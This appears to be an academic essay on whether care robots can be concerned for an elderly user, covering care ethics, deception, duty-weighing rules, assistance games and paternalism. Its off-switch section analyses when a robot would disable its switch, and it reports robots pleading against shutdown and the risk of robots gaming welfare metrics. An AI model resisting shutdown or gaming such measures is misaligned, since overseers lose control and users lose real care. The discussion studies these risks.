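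A robot's concern for someone does not become a means to some further goal just because a designer installed it. Parents love their children partly because evolution favoured parents who did, but they do not look after them in order to spread their genes. Joanna Bryson, who sees a machine's goals as simply the ones people give it, could accept this, though she would deny that the robot chose its aim. People rarely choose to love their children either, so a lack of choice does not by itself rule out acting from concern.

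Still, an architecture-based motive is not necessarily concern. The fixed rule to call Ruth's daughter at 8:20 also produces a goal without any expected reward, but that goal is only to make the call.

Training on a score shapes a robot's policy, but the resulting policy may not be directed at getting a high score. There may be no score once the robot is in Ruth's kitchen. The trained network might select actions that are good for her, or actions that make her smile, if smiles usually went with high scores in training. Good behaviour in training doesn't show which, because either kind of selection would have produced it.

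### Is care without feeling still care?

Sorell and Draper (2014) ask what a companion robot might have to add to its mere presence in order to provide care. One common answer is feeling. The argument runs as follows:

1. Looking after someone is different from caring about them. A person can wash and feed a patient without caring about the patient at all.
2. Caring about someone involves feeling something for them, and perhaps also an exchange of feeling between the two.
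3. Robots feel nothing.
4. Therefore no robot cares about its user, however well it looks after them.
5. Good care includes being cared about, so a robot should not replace a human carer.

Many people find the second premise obvious. *Improving Inclusivity in Robotics Design* reports on a workshop whose participants described care as an act of giving and receiving, and seemed to agree that only human interaction could produce it. Designers can learn from this what the participants mean by "care" and what they would miss, but it does not show that a robot without feelings would look after them badly.

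Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, says the robot provides "shallow" care but lacks "deep" care. In *Health Care, Capabilities, and AI Assistive Technologies*, Coeckelbergh (2009) considers two replies to those who reject robots for this reason. The first is that future robots might have feelings, but he thinks this is highly unlikely and of little help in deciding about care in the near future. He prefers the second, that human care is often shallow too, because much of the work is routine, each carer has too many patients, and professionals have to keep some emotional distance. Anyone who rejects robots for lacking deep care would therefore have to reject much of what hospitals and care homes already do.

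A defender of the argument can answer that a tired nurse who feels nothing at 4 a.m. is still able to care about a patient, and may do so again after some sleep. Coeckelbergh's comparison shows that care can continue through a night without feeling, but not that it can exist in something that never feels anything.

Human care can also improve in this respect, and the defender might say that robot care never will. Coeckelbergh replies that a robot could take over routine tasks and leave staff more time for personal contact. He adds that it is arguably less degrading for a machine to treat someone like a thing than for a person to do so. Whether staff gain that time depends on management, because a care home could buy a lifting robot and then dismiss nurses.

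The argument therefore supports its fourth step only if "concern" means a feeling. A robot could still provide reliable service and aim at Ruth's welfare. The fifth step depends on what the robot replaces. Ruth loses no deep care if it reminds her to take a tablet at an hour when nobody would have visited, but she loses a great deal if her daughter stops coming because the robot is there.

### Care as a practice

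Care ethics, a branch of moral philosophy that starts from people's dependence on each other, treats care as a practice with several parts, and feeling is at most one of them. The political theorist Joan Tronto divides care into four elements. Kimani (2026) argues in *Care ethics and the transformation of care in an age of artificial intelligence* that a robot replaces each element with a technical function.

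| Tronto's element | With Ruth's tablet | What replaces it, according to Kimani |
|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | Noticing that the tablet is still in its box | Sensing |
| Responsibility | Accepting that it is one's job to do something about it | Oversight |
| Competence | Getting the right tablet to her safely | Optimisation |
| Responsiveness | Noticing how she takes the help, for instance that the reminder embarrasses her in front of a visitor | Adaptive feedback |

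Since competence is on Tronto's list, a robot that aimed only at Ruth's welfare would still care for her badly if it brought the sleeping pills. In *Artificial agents, good care, and modernity*, Coeckelbergh (2015) adds that care takes know-how that people acquire by caring, and he doubts that machines will ever have enough. Robots have since learned a good deal by practice, but mostly by handling things like T-shirts and bottles, which takes different skills from calming a frightened person at night.

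Responsibility is the hardest element to find in a robot. A robot can't answer for its failures, so the blame tends to fall on the nearest person. Kimani calls this person a "moral crumple zone", a term borrowed from Madeleine Elish. For example, a nurse may take the blame for an error that began in the robot's design or in a manager's decision to buy it.

Kimani also describes a person with dementia who becomes less agitated when a robot detects the distress and responds with soothing sounds and movements. The robot has worked as intended, but Kimani argues that the calm hides the loss of the care a human would have given. This argument holds only if a carer would otherwise have come. On an understaffed ward at three in the morning, the person may have spent an hour in distress without the robot, in which case it has not replaced any human care.

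Aimee van Wynsberghe, a robot ethicist, uses Tronto's elements to design robots. In work published in the early 2010s, she compared a robot that lifts patients by itself with a powered suit that helps a nurse lift them. Both spare the nurse's back. With the suit, the nurse still holds the patient, sees them wince and adjusts the lift, so a person remains attentive and responsible. Designers who follow this approach ask whether the people and machines together still provide all four elements. The robot itself does not have to care about anyone. For Ruth, who lives alone, the answer may depend on whether somebody reads the robot's messages and visits when something is wrong.

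### Does a robot that seems to care deceive its user?

Robert and Linda Sparrow imagined a care home in which robots wash, feed, monitor and entertain the residents, who hardly ever speak to a human being from outside. The lack of human contact was one of their objections. Deception was another, and Robert Sparrow had already raised it against robot pets in 2002. Their argument goes roughly like this:

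1. Much of the comfort that a companion robot gives depends on the user believing, at least half-consciously, that it cares about them.
2. This belief is false.
3. It is bad for people to be wrong about who cares for them, even if the mistake feels pleasant.
4. The makers design the robot to encourage the belief.
5. Therefore the makers wrong the user, even if the user is happier.

At the Oxford forum, Sherry Turkle worried about deceitful relationships and asked whether people could enjoy talking to such a machine and still be morally worse off for it. She also described a disabled colleague whom nurses had abused in a care home. He said he would still prefer a human nurse, even one of his abusers, to a robot, because he could connect with that person's human story. His choice shows how much authenticity can matter to one person, though another resident with the same history might well choose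 the robot.

Coeckelbergh disputes the first premise. He argues that most people know very well that a robot is not human, even while they respond to it as if it were. In an experiment by Hiroshi Ishiguro and colleagues, a child's eyes moved as if an android copy of her father were her real father, although she knew it was not. This reply works for most adults with a clear mind, but it is much weaker for people with dementia, who are among the main users of companion robots and may forget an explanation within hours.

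It also helps to ask exactly what the user believes. Peltu and Wilks retell the story of an elderly Japanese woman who kissed her talking doll, a Primo Puel. She said she felt safe with it in the house and that it eased her loneliness more than praying at her dead husband's shrine. The doll could telephone the health authorities if room sensors detected a change in her routine, so it was reasonable for her to believe it made her safer. She would have been mistaken only if she also thought it loved her, and Peltu and Wilks do not say whether she did.

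To examine the third premise, Coeckelbergh adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick. His Care Experience Machine would give patients the experience of all the care they need, without any human involvement. Most people would object to plugging patients in, and Coeckelbergh agrees but finds it hard to say why. He argues that care should restore and maintain people's capabilities, meaning what they can actually do and be, and that the machine fails because it gives patients only the feeling of having them. He takes these capabilities from a list by Martha Nussbaum, which includes bodily health, attachment to others and play.

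By that standard, a robot gives Ruth good care if it gets her to lunch with her friend, whatever she believes about its feelings, but not if it makes her feel cared for while her friendships lapse. Coeckelbergh concedes that he has not fully justified adding this demand for reality to his account.

Even if the robot helps Ruth, its makers may still be lying to her about its feelings. They can often avoid this without making the robot cold. If Ruth comes home upset after visiting her sister in hospital, the robot can say, "That sounds like a hard afternoon. Would you like to ring your daughter?" This reply also suggests something useful she can do. If the robot says, "I've been worrying about you all day," it claims a feeling that its makers have no reason to think it has.

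### Building in vulnerability or empathy

Some researchers would rather give robots something like feelings than stop them from pretending to have feelings. In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots from soft materials full of sensors. These robots could be damaged and would have to look after themselves, much as living things must keep conditions such as temperature and energy within limits to survive. This regulation is called homeostasis, and on Damasio's theory, feelings are how it shows up in the mind. Man and Damasio expected such robots to have equivalents of feeling and goals of their own.

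A robot that only looked after itself would be no use to Ruth. Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, took up this problem in *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023). They argued that most work on artificial empathy deals with recognising emotions and responding in a suitable manner, which a sociopath can also do. In their view, a robot needs to be vulnerable itself and to have its own state affected by what happens to others. As a simple illustration, let d be how far someone is from a healthy state, and let the robot try to minimise

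d(robot) + k × d(Ruth).

When k is large, the robot prioritizes a person's fall over recharging its battery, but when k is zero, it recharges while the person lies on the floor.

In the formula, a robot without needs has no first term, so nothing competes with Ruth. Giving it needs creates a conflict of interest that designers must settle by choosing k, and they could have made it respond to her fall without giving it needs. The proposal is therefore more convincing as a route to feeling than to reliable service. Even so, it might not lead to feeling, since a thermostat regulates temperature and hardly anyone thinks it feels cold. Kimani cites the philosopher Carlos Montemayor's view that true empathy takes consciousness, embodiment and mutual vulnerability. A soft robot with a failing battery would have a body and a kind of vulnerability, but it would still be unclear whether it was conscious.

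Showing vulnerability to the user brings further risks. Knox and colleagues describe an experiment in which people more often left Nao, a small humanoid robot, switched on if it had objected fearfully to being switched off. Many gave compassion as a reason. Knox and colleagues fear that people might refuse to switch off a companion even if they believed it was dangerous, and call this the empathic shutdown problem. They recommend that companions avoid expressing fear or suffering by default, with possible exceptions such as a robot pet that users benefit from looking after. A designer could follow both proposals by letting the robot regulate its own state without pleading with Ruth about it.

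*The Incorporation of Moral-Development Language for Machine-Learning Companion Robots* (Plaisance and Cruz, 2019) starts from what a robot says. It draws on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that people's moral reasoning can develop through six stages, from avoiding punishment, through following the rules of a group, to applying universal principles. Plaisance and Cruz propose that a learning companion should answer with questions that prompt reasoning from the later stages. If Ruth said that she would never speak to her neighbour again, the robot might ask how that would affect the other people on the landing.

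The proposal by Plaisance and Cruz concerns the user's moral development and sets aside whether robots can be moral agents. Their robot could ask its questions with any aim. Open questions prolong conversations, so they would suit a maker who wanted engagement. Such questions may also conflict with the user's welfare. For people who talk of harming themselves, Plaisance and Cruz suggest shifting the focus from personal grievances to wider implications, but someone who already feels like a burden might take that as a reproach. Plaisance and Cruz did not test the idea on users, and clinicians would need to do so before a robot tried it on anyone in distress.

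### Two robots at 8:20

Suppose that two makers each offer Ruth a robot, and that the robots have the same body and the same skills. The welfare robot picks the action with the highest expected welfare for her. The renewal robot picks the action that gives her family the highest chance of renewing its subscription. It is 8:20, her tablet is still in its box, and the robots make these estimates:

| Action | Expected welfare, out of 10 | Chance of renewal |
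|---|---|---|
| Bring the tablet with a glass of water | 8 | 90% |
| Remind her from the next room | 6 | 80% |
| Telephone her daughter | 5 | 75% |
| Wait | 3 | 70% |

The actions are in the same order in both columns, so both robots bring the tablet. They also use the same friendly words, the welfare robot because it predicts they will cheer her up and the renewal robot because it predicts the family will like them. Suppose the two have behaved identically for a year.

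Both robots provide reliable service if "reliable" means having a good record so far. If it also means serving well in situations that have not yet come up, the renewal robot may not be reliable. On Thursday, Ruth's friend invites her to a weekly lunch club. Encouraging her to go has an expected welfare of 9 but only an 80% chance of renewal, because she will need the robot less. Suggesting a film at home has an expected welfare of 5 and a 92% chance of renewal. The welfare robot encourages her to go and helps her find her coat, while the renewal robot suggests staying home and finds a film.

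The maker of the renewal robot could prevent this by changing the contract. If the family paid according to an accurate measure of how well Ruth was doing, the action most likely to secure renewal might always be the best one for her. The two robots would then act identically in every situation, and both would pass the test of reliable service. For most practical purposes, her family would have no reason to prefer one to the other, as long as the measure stayed accurate and the contract stayed in force.

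Only the welfare robot has her welfare as an aim. The renewal robot helps her because its contract rewards helping, and the better contract does not change that. Human carers are paid too, but a nurse who took the job for the money may still fetch a blanket because the patient is cold, and would do it even if nobody were tracking the time. The renewal robot has no such motive, so it would have no reason to help her if the contract ended.

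Neither description gives a reason to think that the robot feels anything for Ruth. The robots' identical behaviour can't settle the question, and neither can the difference in their aims. We can even imagine that the renewal robot has feelings for her that don't influence its choices, so that it still talks her out of going to lunch.

Ruth's daughter can't tell any of this from a year in which the tablets came on time. She can ask the maker what the robot selects its actions to achieve, and ask for tests in which the user's welfare and the company's income conflict, such as a few hundred simulations in which the user is invited to lunch.

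## Ways to build a robot that acts for the user's welfare

A robot selects its actions for the user's welfare only if some part of it estimates that welfare. The estimate has to start from somebody's judgement. One design uses ethicists' verdicts on particular cases, another uses the user's own choices, and a third assumes that people do best when they do as much as possible for themselves.

### Weighing duties

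A reminder robot has an easy job until the patient says no. It can accept the refusal, ask again later or tell a carer, and any of these can be a mistake. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, designed a robot to make this choice. In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, Anderson and Anderson score each possible action on three duties:

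- preventing harm, from −1 to +1;
- doing good, from −2 to +2;
- respecting the patient's choice, from −1 to +1.

A positive score means that the action fulfils the duty, and a negative one that it violates it. Suppose a patient refuses a medicine that would prevent harm. Telling a carer scores +1 on harm and −1 on choice, while keeping quiet scores −1 and +1. The robot subtracts the scores for keeping quiet from the scores for telling. Here the difference is 2 for harm and −2 for choice. With Δ for each difference, the robot tells the carer if at least one of these conditions holds:

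- Δharm ≥ 1
- Δbenefit ≥ 3
- Δharm ≥ −1, Δbenefit ≥ −3 and Δchoice ≥ −1

Either the harm condition or the benefit condition can outweigh a refusal. The combined condition covers cases where telling someone hardly goes against the patient's choice and isn't much worse in other ways.

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program of the same name that derives rules like these from cases that ethicists have judged, so the Andersons did not pick the thresholds by hand. The program starts with a rule that accepts every action, then tightens it until it accepts the better action in every case and never the worse one.

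Two cases can illustrate the method if we leave benefit aside. In the case above, the ethicist prefers telling, so the program must accept the differences (2, −2) for harm and choice and reject their reverse, (−2, 2). Requiring Δharm ≥ −1 achieves this. In a second, invented case, a patient refuses a vitamin and no harm is at stake. The ethicist prefers keeping quiet, so the program must accept (0, 2) and reject (0, −2). The current rule accepts both, so it would also allow reporting the patient for refusing a vitamin. The program therefore splits the rule into two alternatives: Δharm ≥ 1, or both Δharm ≥ −1 and Δchoice ≥ −1. Apart from the missing benefit scores, these are two of the three published conditions.

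If an ethicist gives opposite verdicts on two cases with identical scores, the program detects the contradiction. The ethicist then has to name a relevant difference that the scores don't reflect, or use a wider range of scores. The Andersons had already proved that a simple weighted sum of the duties, though easier to build, cannot capture how the duties interact.

Five ethicists tested the program by answering 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. They agreed with the program on 123 of their 140 answers, or 88%, and the majority never disagreed with it. However, 60% of the questions came from cases the program had learned from. One of the ethicists had also worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Without that person's answers, the figure is 85%. The ethicists judged written cases, so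 the study didn't test whether a robot in a kitchen would assign the right scores.

The Andersons ran a prototype on a Nao robot, and Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) later applied the method in a simulated and a real eldercare robot.

### Ruth's refusal, hour by hour

In an earlier version of the reminder system, a doctor entered the time of the dose, the greatest possible harm and benefit, and how many hours it would take for the harm to occur or the benefit to disappear. The scores then rose as the hours passed.

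Suppose Ruth's pharmacist does the same for her heart tablet. The benefit at stake reaches 1 at 10 a.m. and 2 at noon, and the harm at stake reaches 1 at 2 p.m. These numbers are illustrative and don't apply to any real medicine. At 8 a.m., Ruth tells the robot that she doesn't want her tablet. The scores below are in the order harm, benefit, choice.

| Time | Telling her daughter | Keeping quiet | Difference | What the robot does |
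|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 a.m. | 0, 0, −1 | 0, 0, +1 | 0, 0, −2 | Accepts her refusal |
| 10 a.m. | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | 0, 2, −2 | Reminds her again but calls nobody |
| Noon | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | 0, 4, −2 | Explains why it is going to call, then calls her daughter |
| 2 p.m. | +1, +2, −1 | −1, −2, +1 | 2, 4, −2 | Calls someone else if her daughter has not answered |

The published rule determines only when the robot tells someone, so the reminder at 10 is an addition. The explanation at noon follows the Andersons' scenario, in which a care home robot explains the problem to a resident before going to find a nurse.

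Small changes in the scores can change when the robot calls, or whether it calls at all. If the pharmacist judged that the full benefit was at stake by 10 a.m., the robot would call two hours earlier. If the medicine were a vitamin whose benefit never rose above 1, the difference would stay at 2 and the robot would never call. If Ruth had asked it beforehand to report every missed dose, telling her daughter would respect her choice, so Δchoice would be +2 and the robot would call as soon as it counted the dose as missed.

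The robot's measure of welfare therefore comes partly from ethicists who have never met Ruth and partly from a pharmacist's estimates, and either could be wrong. The robot also has no score for some things that matter to her, such as the strain on her relationship with her daughter if it keeps calling about tablets. An advantage of the design is that people can inspect it, since the robot can report the condition that led to a call and the Andersons can trace that condition to the cases behind it.

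Such a robot could provide reliable service within the range of its cases. It also arguably has concern for Ruth, in the sense that her welfare is one of its own aims, because harm and benefit to her affect its choice directly and not as a means to renewing a subscription. Nothing in its design involves feeling. The robot doesn't simply take the action with the highest expected welfare, since it has a separate duty to respect her choice. It therefore fits the formula for level 3 only if deciding for herself is part of Ruth's welfare.

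### Assistance games

Ruth knows many things about her own good that no ethicist could put into a score. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a design that draws on this kind of knowledge, now often called an assistance game. The robot is rewarded according to the person's own reward function, but it doesn't know that function and has to infer it.

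Inverse reinforcement learning, an older method, infers what a person wants from what they do. If a robot adopted the inferred goal as its own, it might see Ruth make coffee every morning and conclude that it should want coffee itself. In an assistance game, the robot instead aims for Ruth to get her coffee.

Formally, the game is M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩, where:

- S is the set of possible states of the world, such as where Ruth, the kettle and the tablets are.
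- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and the robot.
- T gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions.
- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters. The true one, θ, describes what matters to the human, and only the human observes it.
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward for a state and a pair of actions.
- P₀ gives the probabilities of the starting state and of θ, which both players know.
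- γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

At each step both players see the state, act, see what the other did and receive the same reward. The best pair of policies maximises the expected value of

Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ).

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A person can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot starts out treating every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Suppose the person makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, two paperclips when it is above 2/3, and one of each otherwise. If the robot sees two staples, θ must lie between 0 and 1/3, with an average of 1/6. At that average, 90 staples are worth 75, 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 15, so the robot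 makes 90 staples.

The shared reward also gives the person a reason to teach the robot, even if nobody tells her to. Suppose her θ is 0.49, so she likes staples slightly better, and the robot assumes that people always make what they like best at the moment. Two staples would be worth 1.02 to her, and one of each would be worth 1.00. But if she makes two staples, the robot concludes that θ is somewhere below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

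Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found, in a simulated navigation task with 500 random reward functions, that the robot learned more from demonstrations designed to inform it than from demonstrations that went straight for the highest reward. A program played the human in these tests, and older people at home may give less informative demonstrations.

A robot can also be wrong about whether a person is teaching it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares two such mismatches. In the first, the person teaches but the robot takes her actions at face value. In the second, she simply does the task but the robot treats everything she does as a lesson. The paper proves that the pair does better in the first case, whatever their shared goal. Ruth's robot should therefore be slow to assume that she is teaching. For example, if she leaves half a cup of tea because the phone rang, the robot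 shouldn't treat this as a lesson to make smaller cups.

Current versions still have this difficulty. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies games in which the robot sees the person's action before choosing its own, and points out that what the robot can learn from one action depends on the person's entire policy. A tablet left in its box is evidence that Ruth doesn't want it only if she would have taken it had she wanted it. If she also leaves it there when she forgets, the robot learns much less from seeing it in the box.

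### Uncertainty and the off switch

A robot that pursues a goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't reach the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by the same four researchers, examines when a robot would instead leave the decision to a person. In the game, the robot can act immediately without asking the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person either allow it or switch the robot off.

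Let U be how good the action the robot is considering would be for the person, with 0 for switching off. Only the person knows U. A perfectly rational person allows the action when U is above 0 and stops it when U is below 0, so letting her decide has an expected value of E[max(U, 0)]. This is at least as high as E[U], the expected value of acting at once, and 0, the value of switching off, and it is higher than both whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

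Suppose Ruth has a cough, and her robot considers cancelling her lunch with a friend. It estimates a 60% chance that cancelling would be good for her (worth 10) and a 40% chance that it would be bad (worth −10). Cancelling without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. The robot should ask Ruth first, because she knows how ill she feels and it would then cancel only in the good case, which raises the expected value to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

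If Ruth gives the wrong answer with probability e, however, asking is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting at once only if e is below 0.4. If the robot were 95% sure that cancelling was right, e would have to be below 0.05, and if it were certain, it would have no reason to ask anyone who ever made mistakes. When gains and losses are equal in size, as they are here, asking is better exactly when Ruth is less likely than the robot to be wrong.

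Later work confirms that whether a robot lets a person switch it off depends on both her rationality and the robot's uncertainty about what she wants. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) examines robots that can't always trust the human to be rational. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person sends the robot a message about her preferences, and the robot uses a machine-learning model to estimate her utilities from it. If she is fully rational, the robot never disables its off switch. If she isn't, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utilities, and even then it may disable it. The paper concludes that makers should avoid models that don't account for uncertainty in their estimates.

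The result assumes that the person knows how good the action would be and that asking has no downside, but either assumption can fail in a home. Ruth can't answer if she has fainted, and a robot that waits for her permission to call an ambulance could wait too long. A badly trained robot can also be 99% sure and wrong. A maker should therefore fit a physical switch that the robot can't reach, whatever the mathematics implies about its incentives.

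### What people want and what is good for them

In an assistance game, the robot serves whatever the reward function R represents. If R represents what Ruth wants, the robot only satisfies her preferences. If R represents her welfare, the game's assumption that she knows θ may be false. For example, grapefruit juice might interfere with her heart tablet without her knowing. If she asks for it every morning, each request makes the robot more confident that the juice is good for her.

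Experiments on learning preferences have the same limit. Woodworth (2020), in *Assistive Healthcare Robotics and Preference Learning*, tested a method for inferring lasting preferences, those that hold across tasks, from people's choices. A robot guided users through exercises to prevent repetitive strain injury. Users picked the exercises on its screen and could choose whether to do them standing. With data from more sessions, the method predicted aspects of their behaviour more accurately. That would make a home robot less tiresome to use, but correctly predicting that someone will choose to sit doesn't show whether they like sitting or whether standing hurts.

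Preferences also change. Woodworth wants robots to allow for this, but in the definition by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the preference parameter θ stays fixed throughout the game. A designer could let θ vary, but then the robot might raise its reward by changing what Ruth wants, for example by leading her to want only television, which is easier to provide. To rule this out, the designer would have to decide which changes in her preferences are good for her, and that requires a view of welfare that can't be derived from her choices alone.

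In most homes, what the robot does also affects more than one person. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study a robot that tries to maximise the sum of several people's rewards. Known results about voting suggest that people could gain by misrepresenting what they want. Ruth's daughter, for example, might exaggerate how much she needs hourly reports. They examine games in which people first show their preferences through their own choices. A misleading choice lowers the reward of the person who makes it, which reduces the temptation to mislead. In a home, this would be a reason for the robot to give more weight to what the daughter does, such as visiting when it reports a problem, than to how strongly she words her requests.

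Of the readings of concern, an assistance game comes closest to making the user's welfare the robot's aim, provided that R represents her welfare well. The robot's reward depends on what actually happens to Ruth, so altering the record of whether she sat down safely would not increase it. This is true of the mathematical game, but a network trained to approximate it could still learn to pursue something else. How reliably the robot serves her depends on how well it infers θ, and the design does not require the robot to feel anything.

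### Graded help

Robots can also harm people by helping too much. Someone who no longer sorts her own pills may lose the ability to do it. *Human Autonomy as a Design Principle for Socially Assistive Robots* (Wilson, 2022) therefore proposes Assist, a system that tries to give the user just enough help to finish a task as independently as possible.

To judge how much help a person needs, the robot listens for requests and watches their eyes. If they look up from the task while the robot is silent, they may want its attention. If they look back and forth between the robot and something they have just done, they probably want to know whether it is right. From these signs, the system places the person on a scale of need:

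1. The person is working smoothly, and the robot should not interrupt.
2. The person hesitates but may not need help yet.
3. The person wants to check that what they have done is right.
4. The person wants information but may be trying to find it alone.
5. The person realises that the robot may be the best source of the information.

A planning program called the Hint Engine then works out the remaining steps of the task and chooses a hint for the next one. It has four strengths of hint, which Wilson and colleagues took from a manual that occupational therapists use to assess self-care. Suppose that Ruth is filling her weekly pill box and has forgotten Tuesday. The wording here is invented:

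| Strength of hint | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Supportive words | "You're getting on well with this." |
| Words that don't direct her | "Does every day have what it needs?" |
| Words that direct her | "Tuesday morning still needs a heart tablet." |
| Gesture | Points to the empty compartment for Tuesday |

The system also treats the user's preferences as limits on the plan. If Ruth likes to fill all the mornings before the evenings, the robot should not steer her towards Tuesday evening just because that is the next empty compartment. The robot can explain its suggestions, which lets Ruth notice if its reasoning is wrong.

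Waiting for an explicit request would be simpler, but Wilson notes that people may be too shy to ask or unsure whether they are allowed to. But designers with visual impairments who helped plan a guide robot rejected the idea that it should approach people who seemed to need guidance, because they wanted to decide for themselves when to get help. A glance at the robot can hint that someone wants help, but it is easy to misread. Ruth might look up only because the robot's light blinked.

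This design takes its idea of welfare from therapy, where the goal is usually independence. That goal could be wrong on a particular morning. If Ruth has slept badly and wants to save her energy for lunch with her friend, she may be better off if the robot fills the box. Waiting for signs of need could also be dangerous. If she confidently puts a sleeping pill in a morning compartment, she won't hesitate or look up, so the scale places her at the level where the robot should leave her alone. A robot that handles medicines therefore needs a separate check that looks for dangerous mistakes and can override the hints.

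Graded help could provide reliable service if the robot reads people well. It is meant to protect only part of the user's welfare, mainly her ability to do things and make decisions for herself, so the robot would also need another design to notice when she is ill or lonely. It is not yet known whether graded help protects even that part. Wilson describes the lack of ways to measure a robot's effect on the user's self-determination as a major gap.

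### Robots that offer help unasked

Some companion robots already offer help without being asked. ElliQ, which looks like a desk lamp beside a touch screen, can keep track of its user's medicines, offer to set up a call and notify a caregiver if the user feels unwell. It has no access to the user's financial data, even if the user asks it to handle that data.

Large language models make such offers more flexible. A maker can give the model the time, the sensor readings, notes about Ruth and written instructions, and let it decide whether to speak. It might connect her cough, the cold weather and her plan to walk to lunch, a combination that no programmer wrote a rule for. Its judgments about what is good for her depend on its training text, the people who rated its answers in training and the maker's instructions. If those raters preferred agreeable answers, training may have made the model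 favor pleasing her. Unlike the Andersons' rule, the model has no short list of conditions that her daughter could read, and even a sensible explanation from it may not match what led to the offer.

Trials give only limited guidance on whether this helps. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction in the Age of Large Language Models?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 86 studies, found in a July 2025 search, of people interacting with robots that use large language models. Most of the research was exploratory, and the studies varied widely in their set-ups, methods and measures. Evaluations tended to combine the robot's task performance with people's experience of it. Both are worth knowing, but a robot can do well on both by making timely offers in a pleasant voice, without leaving the user any better off a year later.

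In older trials, people's reactions depended on what the robot offered. CompanionAble's users welcomed its reminders, but the weather forecast from SERA's robot rabbit annoyed one woman. Neither trial measured whether the unrequested help improved anyone's life.

A robot built on a language model could offer reliable service. A tester could check whether it also aims to promote Ruth's welfare by watching what it does when the most helpful offer would end the conversation.

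### Measuring welfare

A maker who wants to show that a robot serves welfare needs measures that the robot can't raise just by pleasing its user. For Ruth, they might include these:

| Measure | How a good score could mislead | A better check |
|---|---|---|
| Her rating of the robot | The robot agrees with everything she says | Ask about her life as well as the robot, with standard questionnaires on wellbeing and loneliness |
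| Doses taken | The robot counts reminders, not tablets | Have the pharmacist count the tablets that are left |
| Tasks completed at home | The robot does them for her | Have an occupational therapist watch her do them without it, at the start and after six months |
| Hours of company | Most of the hours are with the robot | Count calls and meetings with other people |

Even these measures can mislead in a particular case. Fewer outings could mean that the robot is keeping Ruth at home or that her friend has moved away. The pharmacist can't tell from the number of missing tablets whether Ruth swallowed them. It is therefore safer to use several measures, and to ask Ruth before the trial which parts of her life she most wants to keep. If she names the weekly lunch, a robot that improves her loneliness score but causes her to stop going has not clearly done her good.

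Researchers could find out what the robot itself contributes by randomly assigning households to one of three groups. Some would get a robot that selects actions for the user's welfare, some would get one with the same body and skills that only carries out requests, and the rest would have their usual care. The comparison between the two robots matters most, as with the working and switched-off seals in the trial of Paro. The trial would have to last long enough for harms such as lost skills to appear, probably a year or more. The assessors should not know which robot a household has.

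Researchers should also record each occasion when the robot did something other than what the user wanted, and ask the user about it a few days later. If Ruth is glad on Friday that the robot talked her into going out on Thursday, that is some evidence that it judged her welfare correctly, though a persuasive robot could also have influenced how she felt afterwards. Her later approval should count for more if it fits with the other measures.

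The maker should keep some of these measures out of the robot's training, because a measure the robot never learned from is a fairer test. For example, if the maker trained the robot to increase the number of tablets missing from the box, the robot could learn to throw tablets away or to press Ruth to take them at the wrong times.

Suppose that after a year, users of the welfare robot take 95% of their doses, see friends twice a week and rate the robot 6 out of 10, while users of the obedient robot take 85%, see friends once a week and rate it 9. A maker who had collected only the ratings would sell Ruth the obedient robot. The other results favour the welfare robot, but its low rating still matters, because some users may have disliked how often it went against what they wanted.

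## When the robot and the user disagree about what is good for the user

Some users may have rated that welfare robot lower because it overrode them. A robot overrides a user when it refuses, delays or goes beyond what the user wants, for the user's own good. A robot that can't lift a pan because its arm is too weak isn't overriding the user, and neither is one that refuses to throw a plate at the neighbour, because it is protecting the neighbour. The first reminder of the day isn't an override either, because Ruth has not yet said what she wants.

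Overrides range from mild to severe, roughly in this order:

| Form | Example | What Ruth can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating | She says no to her heart tablet at 8 a.m., and the robot reminds her again at 8:15 | Ignore it |
| Persuading | It tells her what her doctor said about missed doses | Disagree |
| Delaying | She asks it to throw the tablets away, and it offers to do so tomorrow if she still wants to | Wait, or do it herself |
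| Refusing | It won't bring her a second sleeping pill | Fetch the pill, if she can reach it |
| Telling someone else | It tells her daughter that she has missed a dose | Talk to her daughter, who now knows |
| Physically intervening | It blocks the way to the medicine cupboard | Very little, unless she can switch it off |

The order is only rough because each form's effect depends on the circumstances. A reminder every two minutes can be harder to live with than a single refusal. A refusal also becomes more severe as the user gets weaker. If Ruth can't walk to the cupboard, a robot that refuses to fetch something from it has the same effect as locking it.

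### Soft and hard paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice for their own good. It is soft when the reason for interfering is that the person may be uninformed or not competent to make the choice at that moment. It is hard when the person understands the choice and is competent to make it.

John Stuart Mill gave the classic example of soft paternalism. A man is about to step onto a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought a bystander may pull him back without really infringing his liberty, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the man knows the bridge is unsafe and wants to cross anyway, pulling him back is hard paternalism.

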